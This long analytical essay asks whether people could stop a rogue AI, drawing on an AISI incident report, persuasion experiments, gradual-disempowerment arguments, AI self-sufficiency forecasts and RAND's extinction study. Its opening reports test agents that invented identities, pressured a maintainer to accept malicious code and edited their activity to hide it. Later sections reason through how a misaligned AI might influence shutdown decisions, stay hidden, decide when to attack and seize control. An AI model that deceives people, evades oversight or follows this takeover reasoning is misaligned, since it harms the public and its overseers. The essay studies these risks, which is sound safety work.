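### The software maintainer who said no

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was giving AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, it ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the test and took action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

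In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. It also sent people files and messages, hoping that they or their AI coding tools would run harmful code. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a purpose-built isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

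The case supports the second premise of the consent argument about as well as one case can, because the agent needed a human's approval and didn't get it. But the maintainer was unusually well placed to refuse, since maintainers routinely review strangers' code. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

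An AI is also more likely to succeed if it can ask many people. If reviewers judged independently and caught 95% of such attempts, an agent that tried 50 projects would have about a 92% chance of getting through at least once. An AI is therefore harder to stop if it needs only one person to make a mistake than if it needs everyone to cooperate. But anyone who catches an attempt may warn others, so 50 attempts would be much harder to hide than one.

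The test conditions make it hard to tell how often agents would behave like this elsewhere. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against cyber misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI also can't be sure when, or whether, the agent understood that the people were real. The behaviour is still relevant to consent. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and it did so because a human stood between it and its goal.

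### How persuasive is AI?

A more capable system might not need fake identities if it could persuade people by argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing how well AI and skilled people persuade, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. Several of the researchers are from AISI and the University of Oxford.

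In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved participants' ratings on average, relative to the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved them.

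| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool that let them study the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

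In most groups of human persuaders, the best performer won £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics. Even so, no individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the view they were assigned to hear, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a person, depending on the group of persuaders.

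In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. Relative to the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3% of the bonus, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6%.

AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. The debaters took 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were bad at noticing when their partner made things up. This is a problem for informed consent, which depends on people being able to tell accurate claims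 from inaccurate ones.

But the effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to a level too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

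So an AI couldn't expect to win somebody's lasting loyalty in 14 minutes. It might not need to, since a helper who opens a door only has to stay persuaded for an afternoon, and an AI could talk to a long-term helper every day. But the stakes in the experiments were low. Participants gave a respected charity pennies they had just received, or changed their minds about policies without having to sacrifice anything. Nobody has measured how well AI could talk a guard into betraying an employer, which is a much harder task.

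### Would an AI talk people out of using the switch?

Business Today reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, told CNN that a superintelligent AI would talk whoever controls its kill switch out of using it. *Rogue AI will learn to ‘manipulate people’* (Hogg, 2023) reported much the same prediction from him three years earlier.

An AI can persuade only people it can reach, and operators can prevent it from reaching the people who control the shutdown switch. They can write the conditions for a shutdown in advance, as pilots and nuclear plant operators do for emergencies, so that nobody has to debate the decision when those conditions arise. They can also slow the AI's messages down, since the AI systems in Hackenburg's experiments lost their persuasive advantage at human speed.

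The rule for using the switch matters at least as much as how persuasive the AI is. If any one of five people can shut the system down alone, and the AI has a 50% chance of talking each of them out of it, the chance that it stops all five is about 3%. If all five must agree, the AI has to persuade only one of them, and its chance of preventing the shutdown rises to about 97%. These figures assume that each person decides independently, but one good argument might persuade everyone. Letting any one person shut the system down also makes accidental shutdowns more likely, so companies may prefer to require agreement, even though that makes it easier for the AI to prevent a shutdown in an emergency.

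Hinton is talking about superintelligence, so experiments on current models can't refute him. A superintelligence wouldn't have to wait for the emergency. It could spend years giving excellent advice to the operators' managers and so influence the shutdown conditions they write. But his claim doesn't show that kill switches are pointless against weaker systems, though people often take it that way. A clerk who follows a written rule and never talks to the AI is a serious obstacle to any system that can't influence the people who write the rule.

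### When refusing costs people more

People can come to depend on an AI more than it depends on them. NDTV quotes Nicolas Papernot, the security specialist who described the difficulty of stopping a self-copying program, as saying that it will become harder to stop an AI by cutting off computing power as institutions automate more of their work, because everything else that runs on AI would stop too. He expects the costs to be "enormous". Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, told the same reporters that growing dependence is a more concrete danger than an AI with a will of its own.

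A hospital that adopts an AI system to schedule surgery can go back to its old methods in the first year with a few days of confusion. Ten years later, the staff who knew those methods have left, and the hospital has far more patients than those staff could have handled. The hospital is still just as free to refuse the system, but it won't, because switching it off would mean cancelling surgery.

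Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this worry to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests for two reasons. The first is that people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems can't work without people, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a totalitarian state has to staff its secret police with humans, who can refuse orders or let a coup succeed.

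This applies Hume's theory of power to a world in which rulers need neither subjects nor guards. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states" as a partial example. These countries live on oil or similar income, so their governments depend less on taxing citizens and can be less responsive to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies and used machines as police could be far less responsive still.

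Competition is enough to cause this, even if no AI seeks power. A company that keeps its human managers loses to one that replaces them with a better and cheaper system, and armies and ministries face the same pressure. This resembles dividing a harmful task into innocent parts, except that nobody planned the whole. People who object face the first mover's problem from the thousand-helper example, because a firm or country that holds back alone falls behind and changes little.

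Kulveit and colleagues also explain why, if AI takes most jobs, taxing its profits to pay everyone an income could protect people's incomes but reduce their influence. Citizens would rely on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their work. In the milder outcome they describe, people are comfortable but have little say. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

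Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would fight back long before that. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes things worse. The society they describe slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and revolt. He also stresses that people act on how they interpret a situation. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and the expectation of powerful AI could likewise cause upheaval before such AI exists.

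This is a good objection to the idea that the slide is inevitable. The bank run is also a hopeful example because, as in a bank run, refusal among the thousand helpers could spread very quickly once people expect others to refuse. But Jedlička shows that there would probably be a conflict, not that humans would win it. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would make coordination harder by using their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion in favour of more AI. The dispute is therefore largely about timing, because a general strike would be powerful only while the economy runs on human labour.

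### Can mutual need protect people?

Mohseni presents a more formal version of the same worry in the mutualism paper. Mutualism is the biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners, like that between bees and flowers. Some economists and heads of AI companies hope that humans and AI will keep needing each other, so that their relationship continues to benefit both. Mohseni argues that this hope fails as AI becomes more capable, unless the AI cares about people.

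His central result is fairly simple. Let *θ* be the fraction of its full output that an AI could produce without people. If people stopped cooperating, it would lose the remaining 1 − *θ*. An AI that cared nothing for people would therefore give up at most that fraction of the available resources to keep them working. Let *x* be the fraction that people need in order to live as well as they did before AI. Trade can keep them at least that well off only if

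*x* < 1 − *θ*.

AI also makes resources more productive in human hands, which lowers *x*. In the formula Mohseni uses for his calculations, a fivefold increase in productivity means that people need only a fifth of the resources. Trade could then protect them until the AI could produce 80% of its output alone, provided that a fifth was also enough to keep human labour and institutions going. When the AI is fully independent, *θ* is 1 and trade can't secure people any share. Capability doesn't appear in the condition, so whether an AI has a reason to pay people depends on whether it needs them, however capable it is.

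People could also keep some leverage by being able to damage the AI. The two sides would then bargain, since each could hurt the other. Without either kind of leverage, people's position depends on how much the AI cares about them. Mohseni thinks such care would be hard to preserve, because a system that leaves resources to people grows more slowly than one that keeps everything. If caring systems leave 20% of their resources to people, monitors must take more than 20% on average from uncaring systems to stop them from spreading. If monitors catch half of the uncaring systems and take 30% of the resources of those they catch, the average loss is only 15%, so the uncaring systems spread.

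Mohseni considers the objection that very unequal partnerships last in nature, and that farm animals have survived alongside much cleverer humans. He replies that such partnerships last when the stronger partner still needs the weaker or controls its reproduction. The United States lost most of its horses and mules once it had tractors and motor vehicles, and few people would be happy to survive as livestock do. Another objection is that economic growth will make people cheap to keep. He accepts this, but points out that a low cost doesn't give an indifferent AI a reason to keep them.

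A third objection is that an AI that doesn't need people might leave them alone. Mohseni agrees that people left alone would be no worse off, and that the danger depends on whether the AI wants the land, energy and materials that people use. An AI with a limited goal might not want them. Laws could also protect people, but once people had no leverage, somebody else would have to enforce those laws. If another AI enforced them, people would depend on that AI's goals instead.

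Mohseni says that his result assumes, without proof, that AI becomes more independent of people as it becomes more capable. But a very capable AI could still depend on people for a long time. It might surpass every human scientist while people still mined the copper and repaired the power lines. On the other hand, the model may overstate people's leverage, since most of it treats humanity as a single party that can withdraw its cooperation all at once. A thousand helpers who can't coordinate would lose their leverage well before the AI stopped needing them. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a small group that controls something essential stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent, while everyone else has to rely much earlier on the AI caring about them.

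Mohseni recommends tracking AI's dependence on people as well as its capabilities. That means measuring how much of the labour, chips and electricity behind AI still requires human work.

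## Could AI keep running without people?

Most of the physical work behind AI still requires people. Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, therefore argues in *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* that an AI which killed everyone would probably destroy itself too. (TAI stands for transformative AI.) He is responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would be at least as deadly as everybody on Earth suddenly dropping dead. Heninger points out that both people and the AI could lose such a conflict.

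### What a data centre needs

A data centre needs constant electricity. The power plants that supply it need crews, fuel and spare parts. The parts come from factories, which also need power, as well as metal from mines. The metal travels on roads and railways that other crews repair.

AI chips also wear out. Heninger estimates that a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, lasts about five to seven years. Making replacements requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Only a few companies, spread around the world, can carry out each step, and much of their knowledge exists only in their engineers' minds. Other organisations have found this expertise hard to copy.

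Heninger accepts that a clever enough AI might work all of this out for itself, but thinks it would be risking its future on skills it had never tried. Robots with perfect hands wouldn't remove the risk, since most humans have excellent hands and still couldn't repair a power station. The AI could practise first, but people could notice an AI running a chip factory much more easily than they could tell whether it was lying about its goals.

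This reply is weak because people may choose to give an AI the practice. A chip company that put an AI in charge of its factory would probably announce it to investors. Companies could automate the mine, the factory and the power plant separately, each to save money, and together give an AI all the practice it needed. Nobody would have to ask an AI to show that it can recreate itself, which Heninger rightly thinks would be an obviously dangerous request.

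His argument also applies only to an AI that cares about the distant future. One without long-term goals would have less reason to seize the world's resources, but it might not mind dying with everyone else. Heninger compares this to murder-suicide. An AI could also plan badly and discover too late that nobody was left to fix the generators.

### When could AI manage alone?

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR, whose estimates Karnofsky used in his argument from numbers, described what an AI would need to keep running without people. She defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with their chips, robots, factories and power plants, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". It would have to repair and replace whatever broke, and then expand, which might mean mining quartz, turning it into chips and building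 power plants to run them. As supplies ran short, it would have to find new ones, and eventually make discoveries no human had made.

Today's AI systems clearly can't keep running without people. The definition requires physical means as well as ability, because an AI that knows how to run a power station still needs robots there. Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

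The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks Cotra's forecast is far too early. The two debated the question in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk in 2026. Lee gave less than a 10% chance that AI could keep running without people within 20 years. His median was 50 years, at least 40 years later than hers, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

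Lee's main reason is that machines spread through the physical world more slowly than people expect. Six years earlier, he wrote about Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches, and thought the robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though he can't name any technological breakthrough they lacked. He expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to go from the first humanoid robot as capable as a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired ones. Cotra expects AI to become much more intelligent in the meantime, and companies to automate physical and mental work in parallel.

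### Bodies or control?

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful, but they disagree about why. Cotra suspects the robots' software is a bigger obstacle than their bodies, as she thinks it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, a software breakthrough could make many existing robots useful at once. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands, which lack the sensitivity to touch and fine control of human hands.

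Some evidence supports each view. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won't catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) quotes a robotics company's co-founder, who says that robots can do acrobatics but that picking up a Coke can is very hard for them. It also describes Tesla's robots serving drinks at an event in 2024, apparently under the remote control of people. That slightly favours Cotra, because the same robot bodies could do the job once a human controlled them, though serving drinks is much easier than repairing a machine that makes chips.

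Manufacturers are producing more humanoids. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, almost four times as many as a year before. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives a rival firm's count of 19,100. In *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, Liao (2026) reports a Chinese industry body's claim that China alone shipped more than 40,000.

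The two research firms also disagree about how the robots are used. WAM's source says that over 70% went to industrial and commercial uses, while Counterpoint Research says that over 60% went to entertainment, research and data collection, and only 18% to manufacturing and logistics. They may define their categories differently, since a robot that a shop rents to dance for customers could count as either commercial or entertainment.

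Far fewer humanoid robots seem to do useful work than are made. Manufacturers made over 20,000 in 2025, but only about 10%, or roughly 2,000, went into real-world use, according to Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026). The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026) reports that carmakers, who adopted them early, are trying out fewer than 100 per plant. By comparison, the world's factories have 5 million ordinary industrial robots, according to the International Federation of Robotics' release *117,000 Transport and logistics' robots lead as top application* (2026).

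Humanoids that do work are still slower than people. *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* (Ngo, 2026) quotes an executive of the Chinese manufacturer UBTech, who said in January that the company's latest model was 30–50% as productive as a human, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes. The company aims to reach 80% by 2027, according to TechSpot's *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans*. Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, while shifts last eight to twelve hours.

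The best results are better than that. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that AgiBot's G2 robot worked on an electronics production line for 140 hours without a break and succeeded 99.9% of the time. If a robot like that handled one part every 30 seconds, it would still fail about once every eight hours, and someone would have to fix the problem. Lee expects automation to follow this pattern, with machines doing 95% to 99% of the work and companies hiring people to do the rest.

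### How many robots, and how many people?

Cotra asked Lee whether people should extrapolate from robot production if it were doubling every year. If production doubled every year from the 50,000 humanoids that Counterpoint Research expects for 2026, cumulative production would pass 100 million in 2036, about when Cotra expects self-sufficiency. WAM reports a forecast of about 60,000 in 2026 and half a million in 2030, which implies growth of about 70% a year. At that rate, cumulative production would pass 100 million in 2039. Neither calculation subtracts robots that wear out, and few products keep growing so fast for so long. But a three-year difference is small compared with the 40 years between Cotra's and Lee's forecasts, so much of their disagreement must be about whether the robots will be capable enough for self-sufficiency.

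Durability is a large part of being good enough. Lee argues that nobody would buy a robot that had to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow had worn down, however well it worked on the first day. A human body can work for decades and heals its own cuts. He agrees that the cost of making a robot falls predictably as production grows, but thinks it is much harder to predict when robots will become reliable. Waymo's driverless cars handled 99% of cases ten years ago, but it was very hard to predict when they would handle 99.99%.

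Another obstacle is that running chip factories takes knowledge that only their workers have. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know details that have not all been written down, such as which settings a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge by then because it is profitable, and that more intelligent systems could learn the rest by experiment. Lee doubts that replacing the staff would speed up a factory much, but Cotra is talking about building more factories, which a shortage of trained people does limit. An AI that learned the job once could also pass it to every copy of itself, which no engineer can do. It would probably still have to learn from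 the engineers while they were around.

Cotra guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of human workers. If the number is 30 million and machines took over 99% of the work, there would be enough left for 300,000 people, but Lee points out that 300,000 people couldn't be everywhere the work was. If a mine in Chile has a job that only a human can do, someone has to be there to do it. Others would have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain and track how many people it needs as automation spreads. Lee would especially watch humanoid robots, because he thinks specialised machines will usually leave some of the work to people.

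AI might also become self-sufficient without ordinary robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligence could direct laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and that nobody can be confident this is very unlikely. Lee agrees that enough clever AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades. He points out that engineers are nowhere near building a machine that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird, even though aeroplanes outperform birds in many ways. Slow progress in robotics is only partly reassuring, because evidence about factory robots has little bearing on this route.

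### Living on what people left behind

An AI might not need a complete industry on the day everyone died, but it would need to be confident of building one before its supplies ran out. A commenter on Heninger's essay complained that Heninger misses some obvious partial solutions because he never puts himself in the AI's place and tries to solve its problems.

One online exchange about AI risk imagined that everyone suddenly dies, leaving a single AI about as clever as John von Neumann, with one chip to run on, a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. The AI collects chips and panels from empty houses and data centres and runs another copy of itself on each set. The robots repair each other and build more robots from scrap. A sceptic objected that the power grid would fail within days or weeks, but conceded that this wouldn't stop an AI whose panels worked without the grid.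 He still expected the rebuilding to be painfully slow.

The table shows how long the main supplies might last in a case like this.

| Supply | How long it lasts | Basis for the figure | What the AI must do by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity | Up to two weeks | The sceptic's claim | Switch to solar panels, or run some power plants itself |
| Robots | One week between breakdowns | Lee's example of a bad robot | Find or make spare parts |
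| Chips in constant use | 5–7 years | Heninger | Make chips, or use them sparingly |
| Batteries | 10 years | Assumed | Make batteries, or stop at night |
| Solar panels | 30 years | A claim in the same exchange | Make panels |

Suppose that the AI needs 30 years to rebuild a chip industry, which is one reading of Lee's "decades". Chips that last six years in constant use would be gone long before then. But the AI could run only some of them at a time, and its stock would then last for

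life of a chip × (chips in stock ÷ chips running).

If the AI ran a fifth of its chips at a time, they would last the 30 years. Assuming the world has 20 million usable chips and each copy of the AI needs 16, it could keep 250,000 copies running, about twice the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. This also assumes that unused chips don't age, but one participant in the exchange claimed that GPUs can last for decades with careful handling, so chip wear probably wouldn't end the plan.

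Robots are a much bigger problem. If every breakdown needs one new part, and the only source of parts is other robots that yield 20 each, the AI would have to dismantle one robot for every 20 breakdowns. If every robot broke down once a week, the AI would lose 5% of its robots each week and have about 7% left after a year. If each broke down once a year, it would still have about a fifth of them after 30 years. The plan depends heavily on how reliable the robots are, and current ones have worked for hundreds of hours at a time under favourable conditions, not for years.

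A resourceful AI could do better than this by making simple parts in abandoned workshops and building a much simpler chip industry than the existing one, which manufacturers designed to be cheap to run rather than easy to rebuild. Even so, it would have to carry out many unfamiliar repairs at once, with no people to help and no supplier to replace parts it couldn't make. Nobody can rule out that a superintelligence would manage, but trying this with the robots of 2026 would be a reckless gamble.

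An AI might attack before it is self-sufficient if waiting seemed worse. Let *q* be the probability that it fails to rebuild in time after killing everyone now. Let *r* be the probability that, if it waits until it is self-sufficient, people or a rival they build will stop it first. If the AI considers both failures equally bad and is sure the attack itself would succeed, attacking now is better for it only when *q* < *r*.

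At present *q* is probably very high. It will fall as robots improve and companies automate more of the chain, even if nobody intends to make AI independent. *r* creates a difficulty, because waiting becomes less attractive to a hidden AI as people get better at catching it. But they would probably also be more likely to catch it preparing an attack, so this is a poor reason to stop looking.

### Why a patient AI would wait

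A misaligned AI that could wait would become self-sufficient before attacking, so that it wouldn't have to gamble on surviving without people. Turchin's *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes how this might happen if neither superintelligence nor microscopic self-copying machines are possible. The AI takes control of one country through human figureheads, builds an industry there in which robots make more robots, and then attacks the rest of the world.

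Turchin thinks building the industry might take about a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty. He gives no calculation, and the figure looks optimistic. Going from 50,000 robots to 10 million in a year would require their number to double about every seven weeks, but humanoid shipments have recently doubled about every six months. An AI that commanded a whole country could set priorities that no company can, but it would still have to build the factories.

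It would also be exposed while it built them. Turchin says the country would be most vulnerable to attack at this stage, and that its robot industry would eventually have to rival the whole world economy in size, which would be hard to hide. This would be better for people than the sudden death Yudkowsky describes, because they would have months or years to respond. But they would have to recognise the threat, and they might see the new robot factories only as a sign of prosperity.

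Self-sufficiency may not arrive on any particular day. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the automation of an industry into three stages:

- At **adequacy**, machines can produce something without people, however slowly.
- At **parity**, removing the machines would slow the industry down more than removing the people.
- At **supremacy**, removing the people would increase output, as it already does in chess, where a human partner only holds the computer back.

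She applies these stages to AI research and to AI production, which covers everything from chip factories to power plants. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years and wouldn't be shocked if it had already happened. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy up to a year after that. The resulting systems would learn physical skills much faster than today's, so she thinks production would then depend mainly on deploying AI widely enough and making enough robots. Lee's delivery robots are a reason for caution about that step.

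Adequacy in production is roughly the point at which AI becomes self-sufficient. A barely adequate AI could survive everyone's death, but it would lose almost all its output. In Mohseni's terms, the share of its output that it could produce without people would be close to zero. By the time AI reached supremacy in production, people's work would be worth nothing to it. Cotra expects every country to rely entirely on an automated military by then, and thinks AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

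### Taking over while people still work

An AI could seize power long before it could keep running without people. Turchin notes that it could rule the world without robots by enslaving humans, and Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while people still did essential physical work. Depending on people gives an AI with long-term goals a strong reason not to kill everyone suddenly, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to leave them in charge.

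In the Asterisk debate, Lee describes a takeover in which an AI makes all the important decisions and people wear cameras and earpieces so that it can tell them exactly what to do. He thinks this could be technically possible a decade or more before robots can replace people cheaply. Specialists would matter less, because the AI would have the knowledge and people would only have to follow its instructions. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with it. Heninger thinks the AI would struggle to win over every worker it needed, since they live all over the world and may not share an ideology.

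That difficulty shrinks as the AI needs fewer workers. Lee thinks a society run through earpieces would need tens of millions of people, while Cotra thinks a few thousand might eventually be enough if millions of robots did the rest. An AI that needed only a few thousand people could look for willing workers or threaten unwilling ones, and it would make little difference if everyone else refused.

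Even now, AI's dependence on people protects some of them much more than others. If AI needs tens of millions of workers, that is less than 2% of a world population of over eight billion. The true figure is higher, because those workers rely on farmers, doctors and teachers, who rely on suppliers of their own, and nobody knows how much of the economy could collapse before the power plants stopped. But even an AI that couldn't keep running without people might be able to do so without most of them.

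## Could an AI cause destruction on a scale that ends resistance?

An AI that could do without most people would still have to deal with the people trying to stop it. It might kill so many people, or wreck so much of what they rely on, that nobody could organise a response. Ending resistance this way would take much less than killing everyone, but people often discuss the two as one risk. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, can refer to human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

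This section distinguishes three thresholds. A catastrophe kills a very large number of people but leaves enough government, industry and communication for the rest to respond. Organised resistance collapses when people can no longer detect what the AI is doing, decide on a response, stop it and recover, even if most of them are still alive. Extinction means that everyone dies.

The number of deaths is a poor guide to which threshold a disaster crosses. A disease could kill a tenth of humanity and leave every government in place, but a long loss of electricity and communications could end organised resistance within days, before most of the resulting deaths. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a scholarly review, notes that global catastrophic risk has no single precise definition and that only some global catastrophes would lead to extinction.

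### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

Michael Vermeer, the RAND scientist who examined ways to stop a rogue AI that has spread worldwide, also led a study of whether AI could kill everyone. He published it with his colleagues Lathrop and Moon in 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, and describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try, and they didn't count disasters that left survivors.

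A RAND study examined nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering, which here means deliberately heating the planet with gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusions.

| Scenario | Main obstacle to extinction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads couldn't target everyone or irradiate all farmland, and some people would probably survive the nuclear winter | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
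| Pathogens | Communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach all of them | The team couldn't tell whether extinction was likely, but couldn't rule it out |
| Geoengineering | Somebody would have to make the gases on an enormous scale and hide it from international monitors | A true extinction threat, but it is unclear how AI would help to bring it about |

Extinction is so difficult to cause because even a tiny fraction of humanity is a lot of people. Vermeer points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce eight billion people to 4,000, a disaster would have to kill 99.99995% of them, leaving 200 times fewer survivors than the disease would.

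The RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- It would need the objective of causing extinction.
- It would need control over the physical systems that create the threat.
- It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and avoid detection for long enough.
- It would have to keep running without human maintainers, because it would still have survivors to deal with after society collapsed.

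Vermeer thinks an AI that lacked even one of the four would fail, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. He also thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

The requirement that the AI keep running may be too strict. The study itself notes that a much smaller population would be far more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so extinction could follow a collapse even if the AI had stopped working. It also considers combining methods, which could cause extinction where one method alone would not.

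Although one convincing scenario would refute the team's hypothesis, failing to find one would prove little, because a superintelligence might think of something they hadn't. The Existential Risk Observatory objects in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to these three methods. The study is therefore better evidence of how hard it would be to cause extinction by known means than of whether a superintelligence could do it. Even among known means, geoengineering came close to refuting the team's hypothesis.

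### Where a second analysis agrees

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) divide each possible path to disaster into steps, such as an initial failure, its spread and the failure of people's attempts to contain it, and ask for separate evidence for each. They distinguish between extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, and give no probability for any of them.

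They agree with RAND that a disaster which destroyed global institutions wouldn't kill everyone without some further mechanism, since people live in many places and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. They also agree that, besides intelligence, an AI needs access to things that matter, through machines or through people who act on what it tells them.

The two analyses differ on whether an AI must intend the harm. RAND thinks extinction requires an AI that aims at it. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that poorly chosen objectives, human misuse or careless organisations could each start a process that ends in permanent loss, and that a single action might be enough if its effects continued without the AI. They differ partly because Sienicki and Sienicki consider more than extinction, and civilisation could collapse or people could lose their influence without anyone intending it. For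 extinction, RAND's requirement seems reasonable if the aim can be an intermediate goal. An AI that wanted all the world's land for another purpose might set out to kill everyone to get it.

### Ending resistance with most people still alive

The Existential Risk Observatory mainly objects that RAND studied the wrong threshold. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's roughly nine million inhabitants. The group argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

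One reader objected that this changes the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. That is a fair defense of RAND, but the lower threshold is still more relevant to whether people could stop a rogue AI.

Rotterdam shows that resistance can end while almost everyone is alive, but the Rotterdam figure is a poor guide to how many deaths would end resistance worldwide. The same share of eight billion people is about one million, and COVID-19 killed many times that number while governments kept working. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, roughly one in seven, but still won. The Dutch army was already losing when the bombers came, and Germany threatened to bomb other cities, so the surrender was partly coerced.

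Another reason to expect this is that a response to an AI can fail if any one essential part fails, whereas extinction requires every group of survivors to die out. Suppose that stopping an AI needs ten things to work at once, including electricity, telephones, a functioning government and engineers who can reach the right buildings. If an attack leaves each with an 80% chance of working, the chance that all ten work is about 11%. But if 1,000 isolated communities each have a 1% chance of surviving, the chance that none survives is about 0.004%.

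These figures hold only if each part or community fails independently. Extreme heating would affect every community at once, which helps explain why geoengineering looks more dangerous than nuclear war in RAND's study. Independence can also help people resist. If 20 countries could each stop the AI alone, and each had an 11% chance of keeping its response going, at least one would succeed about 90% of the time. But Vermeer found that a single country would struggle to stop an AI that had spread worldwide. If countries need one another's help, having more of them doesn't provide the same protection.

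A society can keep its equipment, experts and knowledge but lose the ability to bring them together. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how this loss can reinforce itself. For example, a communications failure can delay repair crews, and the delay prolongs the failure. Local groups might still cooperate well. A town could share food and guard its water supply for months but be unable to do anything about a data centre on another continent.

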